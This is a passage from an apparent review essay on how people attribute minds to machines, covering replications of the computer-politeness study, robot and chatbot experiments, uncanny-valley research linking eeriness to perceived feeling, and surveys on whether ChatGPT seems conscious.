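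Heyselaar thinks the explanation is novelty. In the early 1990s, even people who used computers every day mostly wrote documents and e-mails, so a computer that taught, tested and praised them would have been new, but by 2022 such computers were ordinary. She cites studies in which children learned more from a robot tutor at first but lost this advantage after three weeks, and people's enthusiasm for a chatbot friend faded over a similar period. She concludes that today's chatbots and robots may also stop seeming like social actors as people get used to them.

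The novelty explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Heyselaar didn't measure how novel the computer seemed to participants. She supports the explanation by sorting earlier studies into those with novel technology, which found social responses, and those with familiar technology, which did not. But the second group includes a text chatbot from 2003 and robots from 2021, which may not have been familiar to the people who used them. Lombard and Xu describe a 2004 study in which people with more computer experience responded more warmly to a computer's flattery. If novelty were the whole explanation, they should have responded less warmly.

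Heyselaar herself raises a rival explanation. Students in 2022 may assume that computers share data, so anything they type on the second machine will reach the first. They would then be polite on both. The scores in the table fit this explanation surprisingly well. Both were close to the polite score of 5.6, and the spread of answers on the second computer was also closer to the original polite group's. If people had stopped being polite, we might expect both scores to fall towards the 4.5 that people gave when they were supposedly being honest.

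This comparison is only suggestive, because the two samples differ in country, generation and probably in how they use rating scales. Dutch students in 2022 may also have liked the session more. Lower ratings on a paper questionnaire would have favoured the data-sharing explanation, since few people would expect a computer to receive answers they wrote on paper. Heyselaar left out a paper condition because people may answer differently on paper for unrelated reasons. That concern is fair, but the omission makes her result harder to interpret.

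The original effect may also have been smaller than it appeared. A very small experiment that finds a significant result usually overestimates the effect, because only a large difference can reach significance with so few people. The follow-up experiments by Nass and his colleagues make pure chance a less likely explanation, but they were also small and came from the same group.

Whatever the explanation, the replication counts against the claim that everyone responds socially to every computer, regardless of experience. Reeves and Nass held that treating a computer as a tool took effort, but the students in 2022 may have done so without any. (Heyselaar quotes Reeves and Nass's remark about effort as if it referred to anthropomorphism, which reverses its meaning.)

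But the failed replication is weak evidence about machines that look or talk like people, because the experimenters had deliberately removed almost every human-like cue from the computer. It had no picture or voice, called itself "this computer" instead of "I", and never suggested that it had emotions. The original finding was impressive because people seemed to respond socially even to a computer with so few human-like cues. Heyselaar's warning about future robots and chatbots may turn out to be right, but her experiment did not test them.

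### Robots and chatbots

FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 1999 politeness study and records it as failed. In that attempt, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) replaced the desktop computer with Pepper, a humanoid robot that talks and gestures and so provides many of the cues the computer lacked.

In their experiment, 107 students at a German military university each chatted with Pepper for about a minute and a half while a hidden operator controlled it. The robot asked about pets and favourite colours and said it planned to paint the laboratory walls glitter-pink. Participants then rated Pepper aloud. Pepper itself asked a third of them for their ratings, Nao, the smaller humanoid, asked another third, and a tablet computer asked the rest. If people are polite to robots, Pepper should have received the highest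 ratings when it asked for them itself.

Pepper's likability ratings showed no politeness effect. They averaged 3.05 out of 5 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when Nao asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked, and none of the differences between Pepper and the other devices was statistically significant. Ratings of the conversation showed no politeness effect either, and were slightly higher with the tablet (4.36) than with Pepper (4.16).

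This is a problem for Heyselaar's explanation as well as for CASA. Only five of the participants had taken part in a robot experiment before, so talking to Pepper was probably new to most of them, yet they showed no sign of being polite to it. Their answers also complicate the old reply to the programmer objection. They averaged 3.30 out of 5 for having thought about the human behind the machine, though 2.54 for having thought about the programmer in particular.

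The experiment has its own limits. It was large enough to detect a medium-to-large effect, but Leichtmann and Nitsch calculated that it would have needed 222 people to detect an effect of the size typical in social psychology. The conversation also went well, so people may have had nothing negative to hold back. And the robots kept still while collecting the ratings, which made them less lifelike when politeness should have mattered most.

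Participants reported a stronger sense of social presence, the feeling of being with another social being, when Pepper asked the questions than when the tablet did. Their ratings of whether the device had emotions, a personality or similar qualities did not differ significantly. So people may feel that they are with another social being without believing it has a mind or treating it more politely. But with only about 36 people per group, the study could have missed a modest difference in those beliefs.

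Experiments on chatbots give CASA somewhat more support. Liebrecht and Van der Weegen found in 2019 that a chatbot creates more social presence when it writes in a conversational, human-sounding style. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026), a near-replication, found the same, and people who felt more social presence also thought better of the brand. But the effects were generally smaller than in 2019, and the style had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed.

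The smaller effects could mean that people have become used to chatbots that write like humans. But effects often shrink when researchers repeat a study, so this is only weak evidence that the novelty has worn off. Greater social presence also does not mean that people attributed more agency or experience to the chatbot. A friendly style may make an exchange feel sociable even if the reader understands that a machine wrote the messages.

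Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, write that CASA's core assumption remains valid, with Heyselaar's desktop computers as a possible exception. They cite *CASA in Action* (Xue, Dzitkowska-Zabielska and colleagues, 2026). According to a company's summary, OwnYourAI's *CASA in Action*, that study used text mining and surveys to examine how features of AI fitness coaches, such as interactivity and humanness, encourage people to trust and use them. This does not test CASA's distinctive claim that social responses to machines are automatic. People could trust a responsive coach after thinking carefully about how well it works, and this would be hard to distinguish from an automatic social response in a survey.

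Dregger and colleagues provide more direct evidence from three experiments with 395 people in total. Changing a conversational agent's personality affected social presence and people's satisfaction with the agent. But people did not judge its personality quite as they would judge a person's. Agreeableness and conscientiousness partly carried over, extraversion did not emerge as a separate trait, and some additional traits were specific to machines. This suggests that people respond to machines socially without simply applying everything they know about humans.

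### Learned rules for machines

The original CASA theory says that people apply scripts from human interaction to machines, where a script is a familiar routine for handling a kind of situation. In *Building a stronger CASA*, Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) revise the theory, arguing that people may also develop scripts specifically for media and machines. Someone who would ask a stranger "Excuse me, could you tell me the time?" might just say "time" to a smart speaker, without having to remind herself that it is a machine.

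This would explain how people could stop being polite to desktop computers within a generation. Students who have filled in hundreds of online forms may have a routine for rating things on a screen, and politeness to the computer may not be part of it. The revision keeps CASA's claim that people respond without much thought but drops the claim that they always respond as they would to a person.

The revised theory also makes social behaviour even less informative about belief. A person might write "please" to a chatbot from habit, or because she has learned that polite requests get better answers, without thinking the chatbot has feelings. But the revised theory is harder to test, because it can explain any result by saying that people are using either a human script or a machine script. To make a prediction, researchers would need to specify in advance which script people have learned and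 when they will use it.

### Primary and secondary cues

Lombard and Xu instead revise the claim that almost any cue is enough. They call a cue primary if it can make people perceive a machine as a social being by itself. Their examples are a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice, and a human or animal shape. Secondary cues, which include size, language, movement and a machine-sounding voice, are weaker and not enough by themselves. So a robot with one primary cue, such as a face, could prompt a stronger social response than a robot with several secondary cues.

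They also try to reconcile CASA with anthropomorphism by distinguishing mindless from mindful anthropomorphism. People may be unable to help reacting to a machine with many strong cues, such as an android, as a social being. To see a personality in a machine with few cues, such as a car, they have to supply the human qualities deliberately, as children do when they imagine their toys talking to each other.

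This scheme fits Heyselaar's result better than it fits the original one. A text-only computer has just secondary cues, which would explain why students in 2022 did not treat it socially. But the participants in the 1990s should not have done so either, unless they were anthropomorphising deliberately, which they denied. The voice experiments are also hard to reconcile with the scheme. Lombard and Xu count a human-sounding voice as a primary cue, yet Reeves and Nass found that replacing text with recorded human speech made people no more polite. Text may already have produced as much politeness as the experiment could detect, but the scheme does not predict that.

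Pepper created more social presence than a tablet did. Nao did not do so reliably, even though it also has a human shape, which should be enough to create social presence. Neither robot made people more polite. Primary cues may therefore be better at making people feel that someone is there than at making them follow any particular social rule.

Lombard and Xu describe another study, from 2010, in which adding cartoon characters to a computer interface made the computer seem more attractive and trustworthy but did not make its flattery more effective. This suggests that different cues trigger different responses. If all social responses came from a single judgement that the computer is like a person, the characters should have strengthened the effect of flattery too. A face could therefore increase trust without increasing politeness, and trust or politeness could change without any change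 in how much mind people see.

Human-like cues can also prompt a negative social response. Lombard and Xu take the eeriness of a nearly human robot as evidence that people perceive it as a social being, because they would be unlikely to react so strongly to an ordinary object. But people could find a robot eerie either because it seems to have a mind or because its face looks wrong.

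## What the uncanny valley shows about seeing minds in robots

Nearly human robots make many people uneasy, and this unease may be related to how much of a mind people see in them. A robot might unsettle people because they see a mind in it, in which case eeriness would be a warning sign of over-attribution. Or the unease might lead people to see less of a mind in a lifelike android than in a friendlier, more mechanical robot. The uncanny valley would then protect people from over-attribution when a robot looks most convincingly human.

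### Mori's curve

The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the uncanny valley in 1970. His graph plots how human-like a robot, puppet or other figure is against affinity, which is roughly how warmly people respond to it. Affinity rises at first, so people like a slightly humanoid robot better than a factory arm. When the likeness is close but still imperfect, affinity falls below zero and the figure seems cold and eerie. Affinity rises again as the figure becomes indistinguishable from a person. Mori thought movement would exaggerate the curve, so that a moving android would repel people more than the same android standing still.

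Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, explain that Mori coined the Japanese word *shinwakan* for the vertical axis of his graph, and that an early translator rendered it as "familiarity". That translation leads to a contradiction. If familiarity is the opposite of novelty, something with zero familiarity is already completely new, and a figure at the bottom of the valley, below zero, would have to be newer still. "Affinity" avoids this problem, but researchers have also measured the axis as warmth, likeability or the reverse of eeriness. These measures can give different results, since people may dislike a robot without finding it at all uncanny.

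None of these is a rating of mind. Mori's curve is compatible with attributed mind rising steadily as robots become more human-like, or dipping where affinity dips. Mori also drew the curve from his own experience and conjecture, without measurements, so we need separate evidence about what people think an eerie robot can feel or do.

### How well the valley holds up

Diel and colleagues combined 247 effect sizes from 72 studies and found a large uncanny valley effect, with a Hedges' g of 1.01 (confidence interval 0.80 to 1.22). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. People's reactions to the eerie figures were therefore typically about one standard deviation worse than their reactions to the comparison figures. If reactions follow a bell curve, about 84% of reactions to the comparison figures would be better than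 the average reaction to the eerie ones.

But a valley requires a rise, a fall and another rise, and a large difference between two sets of figures isn't enough to show that shape. Diel and colleagues note that some experimenters found other shapes, including an upward slope. The size of the effect also varied with how researchers made their pictures. It was largest when they distorted the features or proportions of a face (1.46) and smaller when they blended one image into another (0.94), although the estimate for distorted faces is too imprecise to be sure that distortion has the larger effect. Moving a face's eyes further apart makes the face eerie, even though it gives people no obvious reason to think that its owner feels more.

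Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022), in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, looked for the whole curve and counted only real robots, which people had met or had seen in photographs or videos. They combined 49 studies in which 3,556 people had rated robots on the same two questionnaires, one for human-likeness and one for likeability. To the resulting 131 average ratings they fitted the equation

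likeability = a + bx + cx² + dx³

where x is the robot's average human-likeness. A cubic curve can turn twice, which is what a valley needs, once at the peak before it and once at the bottom. The fitted curve rose and then flattened about three-quarters of the way up the human-likeness scale. It never turned down. Human-likeness also explained only about 5% of the variation in likeability.

This is weak evidence against the valley, because hardly any of the robots were human-like enough to fall into it. A third of the ratings were of Nao, and almost no average rating for human-likeness was above 3.5 out of 5. Mara and colleagues conclude that they can neither confirm nor reject the drop. They reject Mori's idea about movement because moving robots followed the same curve as still ones. However, only 19 of their results came from still robots.

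The two meta-analyses are fairly easy to reconcile. Researchers can readily make an eerie figure by editing pictures or choosing the right android, but most of the robots that people have met in experiments are far from human-like enough to fall into the valley. People liked these robots, with a median rating of 3.92 out of 5, and liked them more the more human they seemed. So even if eeriness protects people from over-attribution, it can't do so for robots like Nao, which hardly anyone finds eerie.

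### A robot's face, a feeling computer and an unfeeling man

In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner base their proposal that an unsettling robot seems to have a mind on three small experiments. For the first, they recruited people at subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and showed each a twelve-second video of Kaspar, a robot with a lifelike face. One group saw its face, and the other saw it from behind, with only its wiring and electrical parts visible. Everyone then rated how uneasy, unnerved and "creeped out" they felt, and how much they thought Kaspar could feel pain and fear, plan actions and control itself.

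The group that saw the face was more uneasy (1.77 against 1.32 on a scale from 1 to 5). It also rated Kaspar as more able to feel, with an average of 1.71 against 1.30. The average ratings for agency, 1.87 with the face and 2.00 without it, were too close to count as a difference.

The rise in perceived feeling was 0.41 points, and there are two reasonable ways to say how big that is:

0.41 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0.52 standard deviations

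0.41 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.10 of the scale

Here 0.79 is the standard deviation pooled across the two groups, and 4 is the range of the scale. By the usual conventions, half a standard deviation is a medium-sized effect. But the standard deviation was small because most people answered near the bottom of the scale, so a small change in ratings looks large by comparison. The face raised Kaspar's average rating by a tenth of the scale's range, to 1.71, which is still closer to "not at all" than to the midpoint.

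Kaspar was the same robot in both videos, so the rise in ratings is a case of inflation. It is less clear that the face caused it, because the view from behind also exposed the wiring, which may have lowered the ratings for that video. The experimenters also knew which video each person was watching and could have unintentionally influenced the answers.

People who credited Kaspar with more feeling were also more uneasy, but their ratings of its agency did not predict their unease. Gray and Wegner take this to mean that the face caused unease partly by making Kaspar seem able to feel. Unease could also have led people to credit Kaspar with feeling. They gave both ratings after the same video, and someone who finds a robot creepy might start to suspect that it has feelings.

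To deal with this, Gray and Wegner left out the face and directly varied whether a machine was described as able to feel. They gave 45 people a description of a "Delta-Cray supercomputer". One version described it as an ordinary computer but much more powerful, one as able to feel hunger, fear and other emotions, and one as able to plan, control itself and act independently. The computer that could feel made people far more uneasy (3.27) than the ordinary one (1.22) or the one that could plan (1.36).

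In the last experiment, 44 people saw a picture of a man. Gray and Wegner described him as quite normal, as unable to plan or make goals, or as unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear. The man described as unable to feel made people more uneasy (2.88) than the normal man (1.88) or the man who could not plan (1.98). He resembles what philosophers call a zombie, an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but has no conscious experience.

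Taken together, the experiments on the computer and the man include every combination of high or low unease with high or low perceived feeling:

| Description | Capacity to feel (1–5) | Unease (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer, but more powerful | 1.03 | 1.22 |
| Computer that can feel | 4.53 | 3.27 |
| Normal man | 3.68 | 1.88 |
| Man who cannot feel | 1.70 | 2.88 |

So we can't tell from people's unease alone whether they think something feels. We also need to know what they expected of it. Gray and Wegner's explanation amounts to something like this:

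unease increases with |perceived feeling − expected feeling|

People expect almost no feeling from a machine and a lot from a person, so they find a machine eerie when it seems to feel and a person eerie when feeling seems to be missing. This makes eeriness especially hard to interpret in an android. Someone may call an android eerie because they think of it as a machine and it seems to feel too much, or because they half take it for a person and it seems to feel too little.

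One result fits this explanation poorly. Gray and Wegner asked 28 other people how well words for feeling and words for agency describe typical humans and typical computers. If people see feeling as the main thing machines lack, the gap between humans and computers should have been wider for feeling than for agency, but it was about the same for both. Gray and Wegner suggest that people's gut expectations differ from their considered ratings. That may be true, but then most of the evidence for those expectations is the unease they are supposed to explain.

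### Why the two shifts are not comparable

Describing the computer as able to feel raised its rating for feeling from 1.03 to 4.53, more than eight times the rise associated with Kaspar's face. We can't conclude from this that a sentence has eight times the effect of a face on how much mind people attribute to a machine.

The rating of the computer was a manipulation check, a question that tests whether participants have taken in what they read. These participants had just read that the computer could feel fear, and then answered a question about whether it could. Their score of 4.53 shows that they were paying attention and going along with the story. The people who watched Kaspar were not told what it could feel and had to work it out from the video.

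The description also changed the system itself, at least within the story, so anyone who accepted it and answered 5 was not overrating the system. Dividing by the standard deviation does not make the comparison fairer. It would put the computer's shift at about nine standard deviations, which is so large mainly because people agreed closely on what they had just read.

The supercomputer example shows that people dislike the idea of a machine that feels, even if it has no face that could look wrong. But they accepted its mind for the sake of the story, so their reaction doesn't show how often they would see a mind in a machine on their own.

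### Telling people that a robot cannot feel

Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) extended the supercomputer result in four online experiments using descriptions of a new generation of robots. People found robots described as able to feel the eeriest, followed by robots that could plan and control themselves, and then robots described as mere tools. So agency may be somewhat unsettling too, an effect Gray and Wegner could easily have missed with about 15 people per description. The differences shrank when the robot was going to work in nursing. Perhaps people expect nurses to have feelings, or perhaps they are more forgiving of a robot that looks after the sick.

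People who only read about a robot have little to react to except what the description says it can do. In *Reducing the uncanny valley by dehumanizing humanoid robots*, Yam, Bigman and Gray (2021) showed people a robot called Kaspar and tried to make it seem less able to feel. They randomly assigned 782 Americans to watch either Kaspar's face or its mechanical parts. Half of each group first read a short text stating that robots cannot feel pain, pleasure or any emotion and are "merely a collection of cold silicon circuits".

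Among people who did not read the text, Kaspar again received higher ratings for feeling with its face than without it, 2.39 against 1.86 on a scale from 1 to 7. The difference is about 9% of the scale, almost the same proportion as in Gray and Wegner's much smaller experiment. Among people who read the text, Kaspar with its face was rated lower for both feeling (1.58) and eeriness (2.27, against 2.90 without the text).

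This is the best evidence that perceived feeling contributes to eeriness when people can see the robot, but its contribution is probably modest. Among people who had read the text, the version of Kaspar with its face seemed hardly more able to feel (1.58) than the version without it (1.46), yet it was still about half a point eerier, as calculated from the reported averages. Among people who had not read the text, the version with the face was about 1.1 points eerier, and Yam and colleagues attribute only 0.14 of this difference to perceived feeling.

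They then repeated the experiment at the Henn na Hotel in Japan, where robots check in guests. A research assistant greeted 349 guests and told half of them that the robots could not feel. Each guest then checked in with either a humanoid or a non-humanoid robot. The message lowered the humanoid's ratings for feeling (from 2.84 to 2.12) and eeriness (from 3.93 to 3.14), and guests were just as satisfied with the robot. This time the message removed nearly all of the difference in eeriness between the two robots. Perceived feeling may therefore matter more when people deal with a robot face to face, although the comparison is rough because the hotel's two robots looked so different.

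In both experiments, the text was so blunt that the answers the researchers hoped for were fairly obvious, as Yam and colleagues acknowledge. The text might also have made the robot less eerie by settling whether it was more like a machine or more like a person, regardless of what people thought about its feelings.

### A mind granted and then withdrawn

Wang, Cheong and colleagues (2020), in *The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon and the Temporal Dynamics of Face Animacy Perception*, propose almost the opposite explanation, that people see a mind in an android at first glance and find it eerie when they stop seeing one. They base this on earlier research suggesting that people detect a face within about a tenth of a second but need about four-tenths to judge whether there is a mind behind it. People would therefore recognize an android's face as a face before judging that the android has no mind.

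They showed 58 students photographs of 57 faces for 100, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds and asked how alive each one looked, from 1 to 6:

| Exposure | Human faces | Android faces | Mechanical faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 5.07 | 3.14 | 1.13 |
| 500 ms | 4.90 | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 ms | 4.93 | 2.37 | 1.08 |

Only the androids' ratings fell much with longer exposure, and most of the drop came between 100 and 500 milliseconds, as the explanation predicts. But the students always saw the short exposures first, so they had already seen each face once or twice when they gave the lower ratings. Repetition alone should have affected the ratings of human faces too, though it might matter most for faces that are hard to classify.

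To test whether this drop was linked to eeriness, Wang and colleagues tried to prevent it. Two new groups of 22 students rated the faces as before, then rated them again in a version that removed either the fine detail or the coarse shapes after the first 100 milliseconds. In the second round, the androids did not look less alive when shown for longer, and they seemed a little less uncanny (3.99, down from 4.39, in one group and 3.83, down from 4.07, in the other).

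A simpler explanation is that the students may well have remembered which faces were androids, having seen every face several times by the second round. At 100 milliseconds the pictures were identical in both rounds, because the filtering had not begun. Yet the androids' rating at that exposure fell between rounds, from 3.46 to 2.69 in one group and from 3.52 to 2.80 in the other. If the students did remember the androids, they had little first impression left to withdraw, with or without a filter. Familiarity could also have made the androids less uncanny. Wang and colleagues found no reliable change in the uncanniness of human or mechanical faces, but those faces were less uncanny to begin with, so their ratings had less room to fall.

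Wang and colleagues present their results as evidence against Gray and Wegner, arguing that if androids are eerie because people attribute minds to them, the attribution should grow as people look longer. But Gray and Wegner's explanation requires only that an android seem to have more feeling than people expect of a machine, and it could do so even while the impression was fading. After a full second, the androids still scored 2.37 for looking alive, far above the mechanical faces at 1.08. Ratings of how alive a face looks are also only a rough measure of whether people see a mind in it, and an even rougher measure of whether they think it can feel.

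The order may differ over longer periods. In *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, Baker, Li and colleagues (2024) cite findings that people sometimes hesitate to attribute a mind to a machine but become more willing after thinking about it. Someone could therefore see life in an android's face for a fraction of a second, dismiss the impression, and return to it after watching the robot for several minutes.

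### Faces that look wrong

Perhaps an android is eerie because its features do not match, and seeing a mind in it has little to do with the effect. Lifelike skin around glassy eyes, for example, might bother people whether or not they think the android has a mind. Strait, Floerke and colleagues (2017) report in *Understanding the Uncanny* that people are averse both to human-like robots with atypical features and to those that are hard to classify as human or machine.

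Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, compared nine classes of theory by having 136 people rate ten kinds of stimuli for eeriness and coldness. Their results supported a theory based on configural processing, which means perceiving a face through the arrangement of its features. People have so much practice with faces that they notice small errors in spacing that they would overlook in other things. This can explain why a distorted face is eerie without assuming that people attribute more or less feeling to it. They also note that figures modelled on animals can be eerie in the same way. Gray and Wegner concede that monkeys seem to show an uncanny valley, so perceived mind can't be the whole explanation.

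MacDorman's 2024 meta-regression, a statistical analysis of how effects differ across many studies, directly compared the two kinds of explanation. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026), which reports an experiment with an AI counsellor, summarises his findings. A robot's physical appearance often affected eeriness more than written descriptions of its feelings did, and the effect of those descriptions became negligible when people could also see the robot. MacDorman still thinks mind perception matters for AI systems without a body, and expects it to matter more as AI advances.

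If this is right, the findings about the supercomputer and Appel's robots apply mainly to machines that people can only read about. The idea doesn't fit so well with Yam's experiments, in which a few sentences made a visible robot less eerie. In an experiment described by Jang and colleagues, people found emotionally responsive virtual characters eerier when they believed that an AI, rather than a person, was controlling them. The two groups rated the characters as equally human-like and attractive, so a mismatch between features cannot explain the difference.

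In a doctoral thesis, Ratajczyk found that appearance mainly influenced how eerie an agent was, while the fit between its appearance and the mind people attributed to it affected how likeable and realistic it seemed. Most plausibly, both explanations are partly right, with looks accounting for most of the eeriness of a visible android and perceived feeling for most of the eeriness of a machine without a face. If so, a person's unease about an android is mainly evidence about its face.

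### Whether eeriness limits over-attribution

Eeriness may protect people from seeing too much mind in robots. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* cites research suggesting that people may deny a robot a mind to cope with the unease it causes. If they did this routinely, they would attribute less feeling to an unsettlingly human-looking android than its appearance would otherwise lead them to. The falling ratings in Wang's experiment might be an early stage of the same process.

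Yam and colleagues provide evidence that denying a robot feelings makes it less eerie, but this does not show that eeriness leads people to deny it feelings, because the denial in their experiment came from the researchers. When participants were left to judge for themselves, those who found the robot eerier also credited it with more feeling, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.35 across three samples. If eeriness reliably made people attribute less feeling to the robot, we would expect a weaker or negative correlation. Unease could still lower attribution a little while something else, such as a convincing face, raises both by more.

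In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people rated four robots and a human for creepiness and perceived mind. The creepiest robot scored close to the human on perceived mind, though still reliably below. So people can find a robot repellent while crediting it with more of a mind than less creepy robots. People also found Wang's androids more uncanny than mechanical robots, but the androids looked much more alive, even after a full second.

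Testing this idea properly would require making a robot's face eerier without making it any more or less human, and then asking whether people attributed less feeling to it. None of these experiments did that, so eeriness is at best an unproven safeguard, and there is reason to doubt that it would last. On Gray and Wegner's account, a machine that seems to feel is eerie because people do not expect machines to feel. If people got used to such machines, the eeriness would fade, but they might still attribute as much feeling to them.

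Designers may weaken the safeguard further. A company whose android unsettles customers has a good reason to give it a simpler, friendlier face, and people may be just as ready to see a mind in that. Broadbent and colleagues found that the blood-pressure robot's human face led people to see more mind in it and to think it had a better personality. Avoiding the valley could therefore produce robots that people feel comfortable with and see more mind in than they have.

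Eeriness is a poor measure of how much mind people see in a robot, for much the same reasons that it is a doubtful safeguard. A correlation of about 0.33 means that differences in how much feeling people attribute to robots account for only about a tenth of the differences in unease. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, the second-creepiest robot was creepier than the two most mechanical ones but had about the same score for mind. Even if a company's tests find that its robot isn't eerie, people may still see a mind in it.

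People can find even a cursor eerie. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a short essay with an AI model's help, using one of three versions of a text editor, and then briefly try the other two. One version made suggestions only when the writer asked. Another made them while the person was writing, and they appeared instantly. The third also gave the AI its own cursor, which moved through the text, fidgeted and typed each suggestion letter by letter. All three versions used the same model, and the cursor's movements only simulated reading and typing.

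The cursor made several participants feel that the AI was watching or judging them, and some used words like "creepy" or "eerie". The AI had no face, so a mismatched face cannot explain their unease. Other participants said that the cursor made the AI feel more like a collaborator and helped them see what it was working on. Among versions that made suggestions during writing, the one with the cursor also scored higher as a communication partner (77.4 against 64.7), although with only 16 people per version the difference was at the edge of statistical significance.

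Perceived feeling may not be the reason either. Yin and colleagues did not measure whether people thought the AI could feel, but participants mostly described a sense of being watched, which has more to do with attention and intention than with feeling. One participant said it felt "a bit eerie", as though someone else were reading the text. The same participant found the AI easier to ignore than a human co-writer, because there were no emotions to consider.

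## The case that speech, behaviour and knowledge matter more than looks

In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that LaMDA, a chatbot the company was developing, was sentient. LaMDA had no face or body, but it seemed able to discuss emotions, morality and its own self-awareness. Google and the scientific community rejected the claim, and the review *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* treats it as a case of over-attribution.

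On one view, the engineer judged LaMDA much as most people judge a machine, relying more on what it says and does, and on what they believe about it, than on how it looks. Researchers can fairly easily show that speech, behaviour and beliefs affect how much mind people see in a machine, but showing that these matter more than looks is much harder because it requires measuring both in a comparable way.

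This view differs from the three-factor theory mostly over which cues have the larger effect. A conversational manner is also a human-likeness cue, and it could remind people of humans just as a face does.

### Minds attributed to text-only chatbots

In a survey published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked 300 people in the United States whether ChatGPT could have conscious experiences. Participants read a short description of ChatGPT and answered on a scale from 1 to 100, where 1 meant that it clearly had none. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, 67% attributed some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT. In a University of Waterloo press release, Colombatto said the results demonstrate "the power of language", because a conversation alone can lead people to see a mind in something that looks and works very differently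 from them.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 Americans the same question in July and August 2024, about a year after the first survey. 57% gave a rating above 1, which includes anyone who answered 2 out of 100. But the median rating was 6, so at least half the participants were at or very near the bottom of the scale.

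A yes-or-no question gives much lower figures. In the national survey reported by Ladak and colleagues, 10% of people believed ChatGPT was sentient, and 20% believed that at least one existing AI system was. Most people don't completely rule out that ChatGPT is conscious, but far fewer believe that it is. Colombatto's remark in the press release that AI consciousness is "already a reality" for most of the public therefore seems too strong.

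Colombatto and colleagues also asked people to rate ChatGPT on ten intellectual capacities, such as planning and reasoning, and ten feelings, such as fear and happiness. The average rating was 59 for the intellectual capacities and 12 for the feelings. Ratings of consciousness were more closely related to ratings of feelings than to ratings of intellectual capacities. So a text-only chatbot can get a fairly high score for agency even when most people think it feels almost nothing.

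The fall from 67% to 57% is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size (p ≈ 0.01, calculated from the reported percentages). Participants in the second study also did a task in which they took advice from ChatGPT, but this is unlikely to explain the fall, because those who rated its consciousness before the task gave lower ratings on average than those who rated it afterwards. People may have been getting used to chatbots, which would fit Heyselaar's novelty explanation. However, in the 2024 survey the people who used ChatGPT most were also the most likely to see consciousness in it, the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity weakened the impression.

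These surveys show that people can attribute some mind to a machine that does not look human, but they do not establish that its words are the reason. Participants read a description of ChatGPT and may have heard a lot about it, so some of their answers probably reflect its reputation.

An experiment that Ladak and colleagues describe gives better evidence about the effect of words. People rated ChatGPT's agency and experience before and after reading three short prompts with its replies. Both ratings rose, although its appearance had not changed. Some participants may have guessed that the researchers expected a change.

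*The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review that similarly found that people attribute beliefs, intentions and goals most consistently to systems that produce language and respond to what users do. The review also found that people do this even when they acknowledge that the system has no such states. Some of these attributions may therefore be a habit of speech, like saying that a laptop "wants" to restart.

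### Which kinds of text seem conscious

If a chatbot's words lead people to see a mind in it, some kinds of text should do so more than others. Kang, Yun and colleagues (*Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI*, 2025) took 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic AI model. Three researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features, including fluency, empathy and knowledge. Then 123 people in South Korea, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated how conscious the AI seemed in each one, also from 1 to 5.

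The researchers fitted a separate equation for each person:

perceived consciousness = a + b₁(self-reflection) + b₂(emotion) + … + b₈(subjective expression)

A positive b means the person saw more consciousness in passages with more of that feature. Together, the eight features predicted the ratings of 82 people better than chance. Self-reflection reliably predicted the ratings of 39 of them and expressed emotion those of 35, and both mostly raised the ratings. Knowledge was also a reliable predictor for 39, but it mostly lowered the ratings. Claude therefore tended to seem more conscious in passages where it examined its own inner states than in passages full of facts.

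Kang and colleagues sorted the 82 participants into seven groups, and fluent writing raised one group's ratings but lowered another's. *AI models as consciousness attributors* highlights this finding, which counts against any simple rule that more human-like text makes a chatbot seem more conscious. One reader might see skilful metaphors and jokes as signs of an inner life, while another might see them as signs of a well-made machine.

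All 99 passages came from the same model. Unless its capacity for consciousness changed between passages, anyone who rated it 4 in one passage and 2 in another was wrong at least once, just as Ana or Ben must be wrong about the clinic robot. But words, unlike a face, can be evidence about the system that produced them. If a chatbot writes a good plan, people have some reason to think it can plan. Its statement that it feels lonely is much weaker evidence of loneliness, because a model trained on human writing could produce that sentence whether or not it feels anything.

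A more awkward problem is that the study's features overlap with each other and with what participants were judging. The researchers treated the features as sufficiently independent because each had a variance inflation factor, a standard measure of overlap, below 10. But a feature can meet that limit even if the other seven predict almost 90% of its variation. The researchers also defined emotionality partly as experiencing subjective feelings, which is very close to what they asked participants about. To some extent, then, they found that text seems conscious when it seems to come from something with feelings. A cleaner test would take a single reply and add or remove one sentence about the chatbot's feelings.

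### Comparing real AI systems

Text that stresses knowledge seems less conscious, which may be one reason people rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Ladak and colleagues told their participants that ChatGPT could answer questions and provide information, but did not mention feelings.

Their agency ratings for 14 AI systems give the view some support. Cicero, a program by Meta that plays the strategy game Diplomacy and has no body, had the highest average, 39 out of 100. Jennie, the robot puppy, had the lowest, 22. Participants saw a picture of each system with two sentences about it, and the sentences about Cicero mentioned negotiation, cooperation and deception. What participants read about a system's abilities seems to have mattered more than whether it looked alive. However, Sophia, a humanoid robot that mostly holds simple conversations and makes speeches, also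 scored among the highest.

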